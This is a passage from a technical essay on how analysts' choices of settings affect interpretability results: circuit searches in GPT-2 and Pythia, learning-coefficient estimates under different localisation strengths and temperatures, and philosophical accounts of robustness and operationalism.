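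The search procedure can affect which circuit is found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer, and the circuits differed substantially at the same threshold. Backup heads may be one reason. If either of two heads is enough for the task, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first but then has to keep the other, and using more prompts would not change this.

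But circuits with different edges don't necessarily describe different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a prompt, using five Pythia models and separate prompts for rarer and more common words. Even circuits found from the same kind of prompt overlapped by only 39% to 79%, depending on the model. Yet edges found only in the circuit for one kind of word improved performance on the other kinds 81% to 97% as much as they did on that kind.

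The small remaining advantage for a circuit's own kind of word nearly disappeared under zero ablation. This is weak evidence that resampling had caused the advantage, because zero ablation also reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, leaving little room for a difference. Moving the threshold one step changed the circuits' size by a factor of two or three, but changed how well the edges transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points.

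Makou and colleagues also show how an evaluation method can hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any one of them. This practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the search selected.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven of these choices at once in a study of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task: the search objective, the ablation value, the type of corrupted prompt, the metric for judging the circuit, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether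 two competent analysts using circuits would file compatible statements.

A fixed rule converted each circuit into a statement of its size class and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Of the 15,840 specifications (complete combinations of settings), 7,561 produced a statement, and in the rest no circuit met the threshold. Among those 7,561, two specifications chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median edge overlap between two circuits was 4%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of them, placed the circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, placed it mainly in the late layers.

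Mahale then calculated how often statements differed between specifications that had one thing in common:

| What the two specifications share | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation value | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
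| Number of edges in the circuit | 27.5% |

Random circuits of equal size gave different statements 42.3% of the time, so the searches did find something about the model. But no version of the statement met even the study's most lenient standard for filing, which required 80% of specifications to agree. Mahale concludes that circuit evidence, as researchers currently produce it, is not reliable enough for regulatory documents.

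### Different answers or different questions

That conclusion assumes that all the specifications answer the same question, but several of the choices change the question. The four metrics included both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which can require different circuits even in a network of two components. Suppose all specifications using the same metric gave the same answer, but each of the four metrics gave a different one. If each metric were used in the same number of specifications, 75% of pairs of specifications would disagree even though no analyst had made an error.

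In the real results, 59.4% of pairs still disagree when they share a metric. But those pairs can differ in their ablation values and corrupted prompts, which also change what is being measured. A better test of reliability would fix all three and vary only the remaining choices.

Circuit size explains much of the contradiction between early and late layers. The statement about early layers concerned circuits spread over many components, while the one about late layers concerned sparse circuits. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges, almost a third of the model's total, led to the same statement. It must have been the early-layer one, because no other statement about large circuits was common enough. So about two-thirds of the circuits supporting the most common statement were this large. Two analysts, one with a 10,000-edge circuit and the other with a ten-edge circuit, could name different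 layers without contradicting each other.

The excluded specifications also affect the results. The threshold rule rejected only 13 of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness, but 3,083 of the 3,960 that used sufficiency. As a result, about 77% of the pairs that share a metric use comprehensiveness, and the 59.4% figure mostly measures disagreement under that metric.

The small effect of the seed shows that agreeing on a seed would hardly help analysts who differ in their other choices. It does not show that the sample of prompts matters little, because the seed's row in the table could look the same even if changing the seed altered each analysis in its own unpredictable way. Measuring how much the sample matters requires comparing specifications that differ only in the seed.

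Mahale also considers whether the circuits might be interchangeable despite their different edges, as in the copying experiments. The circuits gave correct answers on largely unrelated sets of examples, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is some evidence that they were not interchangeable. However, the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many of them did not reproduce the behaviour well. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that mostly recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Agreement beyond chance still stayed below 0.05 in Mahale's larger circuits, some of which were about 95% accurate.

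Differences in size don't account for all the disagreement, since 27.1% of pairs of circuits with equal numbers of edges still pointed to different layers. The study's figures don't show how much of this would remain if the analysts also agreed on the metric, the ablation value and the corrupted prompts. The figures come from a single task on one small model, although Mahale has planned a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160M.

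## Localisation strength and temperature in learning-coefficient estimates

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a network as a whole, whereas a circuit search looks for the parts that produce a behaviour. The LLC reflects how far a network's parameters can move before the loss gets noticeably worse. If they can move further, the network is simpler in the sense that its parameters can be specified less precisely. Researchers track the LLC during training to find when a network reorganises. The LLC's definition includes no settings, but practical estimates depend on two, the localisation strength γ and the inverse temperature nβ.

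### The volume around a solution

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a trained solution $w^*$ in which the loss is within ε of its value at $w^*$. The LLC is the exponent λ with which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also allows for a factor that is a power of log ε, which leaves λ unchanged.

For the two-parameter loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc with radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and area $\pi\varepsilon$, so the LLC is 1, half the number of parameters. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is degenerate because it is zero along both axes. If both parameters stay between −1 and 1, the region's area is $8\varepsilon^{1/4} - 4\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The first term dominates when ε is small, so the LLC is 1/4. Cutting ε from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ divides the disc's area by 10,000 but reduces the second region's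 area only from 0.76 to 0.08. Lau and colleagues also describe the LLC, λ, as the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when a small tolerance is halved, which is one bit for the first loss and a quarter of a bit for the second.

The steepness of a bowl has no effect on its LLC. For the loss $\tfrac12(h_1w_1^2 + h_2w_2^2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the curvatures, the area with loss below $\varepsilon$ is $2\pi\varepsilon/\sqrt{h_1h_2}$. The curvatures affect the size of this area, but it is always proportional to $\varepsilon$. Each direction therefore adds 1/2 to the LLC, whether its curvature is 0.03 or 300. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters the LLC.

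### From a volume to a random walk

Estimators can use the average loss near the solution to recover λ, the exponent that describes how the volume scales. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is exactly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, and a random process visits each parameter value with a probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss there, then the probability density of the excess loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. This density has a mean of $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. A higher $n\beta$ keeps the process at smaller excess losses, closer to the limit that defines the LLC.

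In a real network the process might wander off to a different solution, so Lau and colleagues add the pull towards $w^*$. It multiplies the probability of each parameter value $w$ by $e^{-\gamma\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2/2}$, and the estimate $\hat\lambda$ is still nβ times the average excess loss. To draw from this distribution, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which works as follows:

1. Start at the trained parameters $w^*$.
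2. Pick a small batch of examples and compute the gradient $g$ of their average loss at the current parameters.
3. Add $\frac{\eta}{2}\left[-n\beta\,g + \gamma(w^*-w)\right]$ to the parameters, where η is the step size, and add Gaussian noise with variance η to each one.
4. Record the batch's loss and return to step 2.
5. After enough steps, discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by nβ.

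The step size and the number of steps are estimation settings. According to Lau and colleagues, too few steps make the estimate too low, and steps that are too large can make it too high or make the walk diverge. They recommend lengthening the walk until the recorded loss stops rising, and discarded the first 90% of the steps in their main experiments.

If γ stays fixed and nβ grows without limit, the loss outweighs the localising pull and the estimate approaches the LLC for any γ. At finite nβ, however, even a perfect sampler would give an estimate that depends on both γ and nβ.

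### Which directions count

For a bowl-shaped loss, one can calculate that number exactly. Let $x_i$ be the displacement from $w^*$ along direction $i$, with curvature $h_i$, so that the excess loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_ix_i^2$. The distribution is then proportional to

$$\exp\left\{-\tfrac12\sum_i (n\beta h_i+\gamma)\,x_i^2\right\}.$$

Each $x_i$ is therefore Gaussian with variance $1/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$. Its average contribution to the excess loss is $\tfrac12h_i/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$, and multiplying by nβ gives

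$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}.$$

A direction adds its full 1/2 to the estimate only if its curvature is well above γ/nβ. At γ/nβ it adds 1/4, and far below that it adds almost nothing. So γ/nβ acts as a soft cut-off on curvature, much as a ridge penalty shrinks a probe's weights along directions with little variance.

The table gives the contributions of four directions whose curvatures range from 300 to 0.03.

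| Curvature | γ = 300, nβ = 10 | γ = 3, nβ = 10 | γ = 0.01, nβ = 30 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.250 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.045 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.75 | 1.49 | 1.99 | 2 |

The estimates of 0.75 and 1.49 contain no sampling error. They correctly count the directions that are steep compared with 30 and 0.3, respectively, with each direction contributing at most 1/2.

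Published studies use very different cut-offs. The settings in the first column of the table above come from *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, which reports them for the language model Pythia-6.9B. Those in the third column come from the study of in-context linear regression transformers discussed earlier, which searched for a plateau.

| Networks | γ | nβ | Cut-off γ/nβ |
|---|---|---|---|
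| Deep linear networks, 100,000 examples | 1 | about 8,700 | 0.0001 |
| Transformers for in-context linear regression | 0.01 | 30 | 0.0003 |
| Two-layer networks for modular addition | 5 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300 | 10 | 30 |

The cut-offs for the two transformer studies differ by a factor of 90,000. Lau and colleagues, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* and Cullen and colleagues, who studied modular addition, all write the pull with a factor of 1/2, so differences in that notation do not contribute to the gap. Omitting the factor would only double the actual cut-off. How much the estimates change depends on how many of a network's curvatures lie between the two cut-offs, so the estimates need not differ by the same factor as the cut-offs. Curvatures also differ in scale from one network to another.

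The pull also affects how long the walk has to be. In a direction with curvature $h$, the walk needs well over $1/(\eta(n\beta h+\gamma))$ steps to reach its full spread. With γ = 300 and a step size of 0.0001, one of the two used for Pythia-6.9B, this number is at most 33 for any direction in a bowl, so the 100 steps used there are nearly enough. With γ = 0.01, nβ = 30 and a step size of 0.00005, it is about 22,000 for a direction with a curvature of 0.03. An analyst who lowers γ without lengthening the walk might see little change only because the walk is now too short, and wrongly conclude that γ hardly matters. γ is therefore another setting that changes both the target and the error, since a strong pull gives quick, steady estimates of a quantity further from the LLC.

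### Degenerate directions

The main reason to use the LLC is that it accounts for degenerate directions, but the quadratic formula assigns no contribution to these directions, which have zero curvature. Suppose the loss rises as the fourth power of a parameter, which gives an LLC of 1/4. Integrating the distribution numerically at nβ = 10 gives an estimate of 0.18 for γ = 3 and 0.0003 for γ = 300. Strong localisation keeps the sampler close to the minimum, where the loss barely rises.

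Even a weak pull may leave the limit out of reach. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the loss $u^2v^2$, which has an LLC of 1/2. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, a perfect sampler would return about 0.43. The gap is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\log(16\,n\beta/\gamma^2) - 0.58},$$

which falls so slowly that halving it would require an nβ about 1.4 million times higher.

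Cullen and colleagues suggest handling slow corrections of this kind by computing estimates at several values of nβ, plotting them against 1/log(nβ) and extending the line to zero on that axis. This works if a logarithmic term causes most of the gap between the estimate and the LLC. In the quadratic formula the gap has a different form, and for directions well above the cut-off it shrinks in proportion to 1/nβ, so the extended line would not necessarily give the LLC.

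### A slope without a valley

So far $w^*$ has been a minimum of the loss. Researchers who follow a network through training also compute estimates at checkpoints where the loss is still falling. To see what a slope does on its own, Cai considers a loss that is exactly linear near the checkpoint, with gradient $g$ and no curvature. The distribution is then Gaussian, centred at $-n\beta g/\gamma$ from the checkpoint, with variance 1/γ in every direction. The walk settles downhill, where the loss is lower than at its starting point, so the usual estimate is negative:

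$$n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L]-L(w^*)\right) = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

An alternative estimator multiplies the variance of the loss by $(n\beta)^2$. For an ideal minimum it also gives λ, because the distribution of excess loss derived above has variance $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$. Unlike the first estimator, it doesn't require the loss at the minimum, which is unknown during training. But on the linear loss, which has no minimum, it gives the same number as the first estimator with a positive sign. With a gradient of length 0.1, nβ = 10 and γ = 1, the two estimators return −1 and 1. With γ = 100 they return −0.01 and 0.01. The size of both estimates depends on the radius $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ within which the pull holds the walk.

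Cai then used the variance estimator to follow five small networks as they learned to recognise handwritten digits. Small batches add noise to each recorded loss, which inflates the variance, so Cai evaluated the loss many times at the same parameters, estimated the noise and subtracted it. The corrected estimate averaged 1,385 after one pass through the data, 180 after 40 passes and 228 after 100. Without this correction, the estimate kept falling, from 3,084 to 801 to 559. The usual estimator, based on the average loss, started at −3,161, as expected on a steep slope of the loss.

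To check whether the fall and later rise depended on the radius, Cai repeated the measurement at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original radius, a 64-fold range in γ. The pattern appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius, and the exception was at the largest radius. The size of the estimate was much less stable. At 40 passes, the corrected estimate rose from 65 at the smallest radius to 840 at the largest. The late fall in the uncorrected estimate became a rise, on average, at the largest radius.

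This is decent evidence that the pattern does not come from one choice of γ, at least for this kind of network, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the valley. When Cai removed the part of the loss that a straight slope would predict, the late rise disappeared on average at every radius and remained in only three of the 20 combinations. Cai therefore treats the result as a reading at a stated radius, not as an estimate of the LLC. The step size also stayed the same throughout, so some of the change with radius may come from the sampler.

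### How to choose γ

Cullen and colleagues ran the most direct test of what γ does at the end of training. They trained one network and varied only the sampler's γ and step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and, at each step size, were log-linearly related to γ. Cullen and colleagues attribute this to the volume of parameters the walk can reach, which grows exponentially as γ's pull weakens.

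The quadratic formula suggests a simpler contribution. When γ is far larger than nβ times every curvature, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\sum_i h_i,$$

so a tenfold increase in γ cuts it to a tenth. In that range the estimate is just a rescaled measure of total curvature. Unlike the LLC, total curvature changes when someone rewrites the same network in different units. As γ falls, the estimate levels off at half the number of curved directions, and networks with a wide spread of curvatures can take a long stretch of γ to get there.

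A dependence this strong makes it hard to check a theoretical value. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for the LLC of the two-layer networks in their experiments, $\tfrac12K(3p-1)$, where $K$ is the number of hidden neurons and $p$ is the modulus. For $K$ = 1,024 and $p$ = 53 it gives 80,896, slightly less than half of the 162,816 parameters. They kept the sampler's settings fixed and tested whether the estimate grew linearly with $K$ and with $p$, which it did, but they didn't try to match the formula's value.

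Cullen and colleagues regard γ as optional and would raise nβ first, whereas Lau and colleagues treat a moderate pull as normal. Lau and colleagues say a stronger pull can help if the walk strays into regions of lower loss and produces a negative estimate, but one that is too strong outweighs the gradient of the loss. For walks that fail in this way or diverge, they advise keeping γ between 1 and 10, taking smaller steps and making the walk longer.

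Raising either γ or nβ keeps the walk closer to $w^*$, since its spread along a curved direction is $1/\sqrt{n\beta h+\gamma}$. But raising γ also raises the cut-off γ/nβ, whereas raising nβ lowers it, so Cullen and colleagues' advice is better for approaching the LLC. However, the walk becomes unstable if $\eta(n\beta h+\gamma)$ exceeds 4 in the steepest direction, so a tenfold increase in nβ requires steps about a tenth as large. Raising nβ also does nothing along directions in which the loss is exactly flat. Their networks have one such direction for every hidden neuron, because scaling up its incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Without some pull from γ, the walk would drift along these directions indefinitely, which may be why they used γ = 5 in their main experiments.

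Neither piece of advice makes sense for γ alone, because the cut-off also depends on nβ. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 with deep linear networks, where nβ was at least 8,700. The same γ with nβ = 10 would give a cut-off of 0.1, at least 870 times as high.

### Temperature and rare patterns

The cut-off on curvature also reduces the contribution of patterns that are rare in the training data. Suppose that, for each context, a model has a separate weight that determines how it divides its prediction between two equally likely next words. The loss has a curvature of 0.25 in that weight each time the context occurs, so a context that makes up a fraction $q$ of the data contributes an average curvature of $0.25q$. With γ = 1 and nβ = 100, a weight counts for half its full share when its context makes up 4% of the data. With nβ = 1,000, this falls to 0.4%, so a higher inverse temperature brings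 rarer patterns into the estimate.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet developed this idea for language models without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. They put the probability of each continuation after each context into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into modes. Each mode has a strength and links a group of contexts to a group of continuations. In a large collection of text, one strong mode linked contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the word "to", and another linked unfinished brackets to the closing bracket. If one sequence always follows another and never occurs elsewhere, the pair forms its own mode, whose strength is the square root of the pair's probability. Dropping the weak modes and taking the closest valid probability distribution gives what they call an effective distribution.

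Their theorem says that an LLC estimate barely changes if the effective distribution replaces the true one. For a constant step size, and leaving out terms that more data can make arbitrarily small, the difference between the two estimates is at most

$$\frac{n\beta\,QA}{\gamma/n\beta - M} + 2n\beta B.$$

Here $A$ bounds how much the dropped modes can change the gradient of the loss, and $B$ bounds how much they can change the loss itself. $Q$ is the steepest slope of the loss in the region the walk visits, and $M$ bounds the curvature there. For the proof, Chen and Murfet compare two walks with identical noise, one on each distribution. At every step the dropped modes can push the walks apart by an amount proportional to $A$, while the pull towards $w^*$ draws them together.

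The theorem assumes that $A$ and $B$ are small, meaning that the model cannot yet learn much from the dropped modes. Chen and Murfet argue this is plausible because models seem to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones, but they do not measure $A$ or $B$. The proof also requires large batches, whereas researchers usually run the sampler with small ones.

The theorem also makes the more awkward assumption that $M$ is below γ/nβ. With the Pythia-6.9B settings, every curvature would have to be under 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large transformers, but they cite an estimate of 150 for the largest curvature in a trained image network. They point out that halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, closer to that figure. But γ/nβ is the cut-off from the quadratic formula, so the theorem covers only cases in which every direction lies below the cut-off and adds less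 than half of its full share. The suggested change would also move the learning-coefficient estimate further from the LLC.

The assumption may be stricter than necessary, so the conclusion could hold well beyond the cases the theorem covers. The proof allows for curvature driving the two walks apart, as it does on a ridge, but in a valley curvature helps the pull bring them together. For a bowl-shaped loss, the gap between the walks stays below $n\beta A/\gamma$ however steep the sides are, provided the steps are small enough for the sampler to be stable.

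Chen and Murfet interpret the inverse temperature as a control of resolution. Since nβ multiplies the whole bound, a larger nβ requires smaller $A$ and $B$ to keep the two estimates indistinguishable, so fewer modes can be dropped. This interpretation goes a little beyond the theorem, which is an upper bound. The theorem shows that some modes have almost no effect on the estimate, but not that the estimate responds to all the others. The example with one weight per context shows such a response, but only for a very simple model.

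The theorem may also explain why estimates from partly trained language models look sensible. The estimator's theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely for these models. But $w^*$ might be a minimum for the effective distribution, which leaves out what the model has not yet learned. Chen and Murfet consider this more plausible than the original assumption, but do not claim to have settled the question.

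### Comparisons at fixed settings

Most researchers who use the LLC care more about how it changes than about its exact value, and they can hold γ and nβ constant when comparing estimates. There is a good deal of evidence that these comparisons are informative.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on more than 500 randomly generated deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps and whose learning coefficients are known exactly from theory. Even the absolute estimates closely matched the theoretical values, in networks with up to 100 million parameters. The settings were favourable, with cut-offs of 0.0001 or less and walks of 10,000 to 50,000 steps. Lau and colleagues also based their recommendations for using the estimator largely on these networks, because they could check which settings gave the right answer, which nobody can do for ordinary networks.

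For ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues rely on relative values of the learning-coefficient estimate. They trained it with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, and kept the sampler's settings the same within each set of runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. The training loss could not have revealed these differences because it was close to zero in most runs. For transformers, they cite Hoogland and colleagues, who used changes in the estimate during training to detect when small language models began to learn from examples in their context.

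Cullen and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. On modular addition, the learning-coefficient estimate, which used only the training data, rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on new examples climbed. Accuracy on the training data had stopped changing long before. Cullen and colleagues averaged the curves over 100 random seeds and found similar ones for other moduli, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

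Fixing the settings makes two estimates comparable in that both apply the same cut-off, but it doesn't guarantee that they rank two networks as the LLC would. Suppose one network has two directions with a curvature of 300, and another has four with a curvature of 3. Their LLCs are 1 and 2. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the estimates are 0.91 and 0.18, so the first network looks more complex. With γ = 3, they are 1.00 and 1.82, which reverses the order. The same can happen between two checkpoints of one network if training changes the steepness of its directions but not their number.

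Cullen and colleagues also tracked total curvature, which rose and fell with the LLC estimate until the network had generalised. After that, total curvature increased while the estimate continued to fall, so at γ = 5 and nβ = 30 the estimate was not simply a rescaled total curvature. They conclude that the network was becoming simpler while its remaining directions grew sharper. Under the quadratic formula, however, some directions may only have become shallower than the cut-off of about 0.17, without going flat. The LLC of those directions would then not have changed, and a sampler with a lower cut-off and a long enough walk would still count them.

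## What it means for a finding to be setting-invariant

A finding is setting-invariant if a stated aspect of it stays the same across a stated range of settings. A claim of invariance means little unless it specifies both the aspect and the range. In learning-coefficient estimates, for example, changing the localisation strength can reverse which of two networks looks more complex, yet one estimate fell and then rose during training across a 64-fold change in the same setting. Calling the tool itself stable or unstable is therefore too crude, since some of its findings are invariant and others are not.

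A finding can be invariant over some range of settings without being invariant over all of them. The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, for example, is a steady rise with a fine ripple. When an analyst measures its slope across a window from $-h$ to $h$, the result is within 0.1 of 1 whenever $h$ is at least 1, so the value is invariant to that tolerance over this range. The sign is invariant over a wider range, since the slope is positive for every $h$ above about 0.098. Neither is invariant over all window sizes, because the slope is negative for $h$ between about 0.082 and 0.098 and positive again below that.

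### Five kinds of invariance

Let $T(s)$ be a tool's target at setting $s$. At least five different things can stay fixed as $s$ varies:

- The value can stay the same, so that $T(s)$ is one number throughout the range. For example, a component that adds 3 or −3 to a network's output with equal probability scores 9 under both zero and mean ablation, because its mean is zero.
- The ordering of cases can stay the same while their values change. With all ten probes that Voita and Titov tried, real part-of-speech tags had a shorter codelength than random ones.
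- A qualitative pattern can recur. The fall and rise in Cai's estimate did so in nearly every combination of network and sampling radius.
- $T(s)$ can converge to a limit as the setting goes to an extreme, even if it differs at every finite setting. The learning-coefficient estimate approaches the LLC as the inverse temperature grows, whatever the fixed localisation strength.
- A known rule can convert a reading at one setting exactly into the reading at another. For a linear model, adding a fixed correction to each feature's attribution does this for any two baselines.

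Equal values are the strongest kind of invariance, because they also preserve every ordering and pattern. The other kinds can't be ranked simply by strength. In the lending example, moving the baseline from zero to the average applicant lowers everyone's income attribution by the same amount, so applicants keep their order on income. But one applicant's income attribution falls from above their debt attribution to below it. Converting between the two baselines loses no information, yet it reverses an ordering that the applicant might care about.

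A limit also depends on the direction in which the setting changes, so that direction must be specified. The slope of the rippled line goes to 6 as the window narrows and to 1 as it widens, and a penalised probe also has a different limit at each end of its range. Some limits are useless, such as LIME's, where all the coefficients go to zero as the bandwidth does. Analysts may learn little from even a useful limit about results at the settings they can use in practice, since LLC estimates at a finite setting can rank two networks in the wrong order.

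The invariant part of a finding may be more abstract than the tool's output. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed. Those studies compared networks, not settings. A circuit could recur in every network that a laboratory trains and still depend on the ablation value.

### When invariance misleads

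Some properties hold at every setting because the tool's formula guarantees them. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline. For a bowl-shaped loss, a stronger localising pull always lowers the LLC estimate. Both hold whatever the network has learned, so confirming them at many settings provides no evidence about how it works.

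All the settings an analyst tries may also share a bias. No penalty strength lets a linear probe read an exclusive-or, and every small penalty on the sum of an SAE's activations favours an "animal" latent that is inactive on dogs. Trying more penalties would reveal neither problem, because it doesn't change the form of the probe or the loss.

A range of settings can look wide and still be too narrow to matter. Varying a probe's penalty 10,000-fold, from 0.001 to 10, would rotate the probe a long way in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model. In their Gemma model, whose activations vary far more, the same change would hardly affect the probe in most directions.

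An analyst can also miss a change in the result that occurs between the tested settings. Measuring the rippled line with half-widths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 gives a positive slope every time, even though the slope is negative for some half-widths in between.

### Agreement between independent methods

Changing one tool's settings leaves the rest of the tool unchanged, so a natural next step is to compare different tools. Scientists have argued about what such comparisons prove since 1966, when the population biologist Richard Levins defended using several simplified models of the same process and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that every simplified model contains false assumptions, but a result that follows from many models with different false assumptions may not depend on any of them.

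Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, included measurement in the same family of methods, which he called robustness analysis. An investigator applies several independent methods and looks for what their results have in common. They then work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain any failures.

Checking a finding with several methods helps partly because independent methods rarely all fail together. If each of $m$ independent methods fails with probability $p$, they all fail together with probability $p^m$, so three methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each method's failures come from an assumption that all three share, they fail together at least 5% of the time, and adding more methods with the same assumption can't bring the rate below that. Wimsatt warns that investigators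 who wrongly presume their methods are independent will find an illusory robustness.

SmoothGrad and the simplified version of LIME have the same limit when they use equal amounts of noise. If both methods highlight the same words in a prompt, their estimates have probably converged, but their agreement is not independent evidence about which words matter.

In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's method, saying that robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, restates their argument as three cases. If one model in a set is true and every model implies a result, the result is true. If all the models are false, their agreement doesn't make the result true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that models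 may agree because of something they share rather than because of anything in the world.

Levins replied that most models are partly true, and that the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share, $V_i$ the assumptions that only model $i$ makes, and $R$ the result. If $C$ and $V_i$ together imply $R$ for every $i$, and the $V_i$ cover all the possibilities, then $C$ implies $R$ by itself. If the $V_i$ cover a wide range of possibilities but not all of them, the analyst can still have some confidence that $C$ usually leads to $R$. The analyst still needs observations to establish whether $C$ is true.

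Suppose an analyst trains SAEs of many widths and finds a latent for legal language in all of them. In the terms of this reply, $C$ consists of the network's activations and the SAE's loss function, and each $V_i$ is a width. The sweep supports the conclusion that the activations and the loss together produce the latent, but it can't separate their contributions because the loss never changed. Orzack and Sober's objection applies fully to anyone who credits the latent to the network alone. To answer it, the analyst would have to change the form of the loss or find evidence that doesn't involve an SAE, as Chanin and colleagues did when they compared latents with the known first letters of words.

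Wimsatt's last step, explaining failures, can also turn a lack of invariance into a finding. In one of Miller and colleagues' small programmed transformers, zero ablation and resampling gave different results for an edge because it carried only the letters' positions. An analyst who understood why the results differed would know more about the edge than one who had tried a single ablation value.

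### Findings that name their setting

A finding that depends on a setting can still be exactly true. For a rectangle 2 wide and 3 high, the statement "the width contributes 3" is incomplete until we add "compared with a baseline of zero." An analyst who prefers another baseline can then check the statement and agree, because the baseline is now part of the quantity. Such a quantity is still a fact about the network, since the network determines the answer once the analyst has specified the question.

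The physicist Percy Bridgman turned this idea into a general rule in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Bridgman had created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Existing gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had to devise a succession of new ones. This raises the question of whether "pressure" means the same thing on every gauge.

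Bridgman held that with "more than one set of operations, we have more than one concept", so he treated length measured with a ruler and length measured with a light signal as different quantities. Scientists may use one name for both if the two methods agree wherever both apply. But Bridgman saw this agreement as a practical reason to keep the name, and was wary of inferring that the methods measure the same thing.

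Taken literally, the rule that a procedure defines the quantity it measures makes every measurement correct by definition, as the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised. An SAE trained with too few active latents could never be wrong, because its training would define what counts as a concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could call some of their SAEs wrong because they used "concept" to mean a direction that had generated the data, regardless of what an SAE returned. A setting can be wrong whenever the quantity is understood to be more than whatever the procedure returns.

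The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat the aim of a simple, unified account of nature. Under the rule, Mahale's study of a single behaviour in GPT-2 Small would involve 15,840 concepts of a circuit, one for each specification.

The five kinds of invariance let analysts keep Bridgman's caution and avoid most of this multiplication. If readings at different settings have the same value, approach a common limit or convert exactly, analysts have a reason to treat them as measurements of one quantity. This is compatible with Bridgman's view that analysts have to demonstrate such unity. If the readings share only an ordering or a pattern, analysts may use one name for that ordering or pattern, but they still need to report the settings with the numbers.

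### One right setting

Some researchers think that a tool can have one correct setting, at which it returns the network's own units, and that other settings return distorted versions of those units. The toy models with a known L0 make this plausible.

The best general argument relies on identifiability. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if the evidence determines the correct class but not which member is correct. Researchers hope to use an SAE to identify a network's concepts up to order and scale, since neither affects what the latents mean. If the data satisfy suitable assumptions, all dictionaries that fit equally well belong to the same class, and minimizing the training loss leads to the correct class.

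Reconstruction alone can't make a finding setting-invariant. If someone rotates an autoencoder's internal coordinates and has the decoder undo the rotation, the output is unchanged. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the sparsity requirement determines which of the two versions is preferred, but the strength of that requirement is itself the setting in dispute.

Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, a method that gets more of its information from the data. It trains on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts, and a theorem guarantees that the autoencoders recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, so even with the guarantee, the result depends on which variations the researcher can observe.

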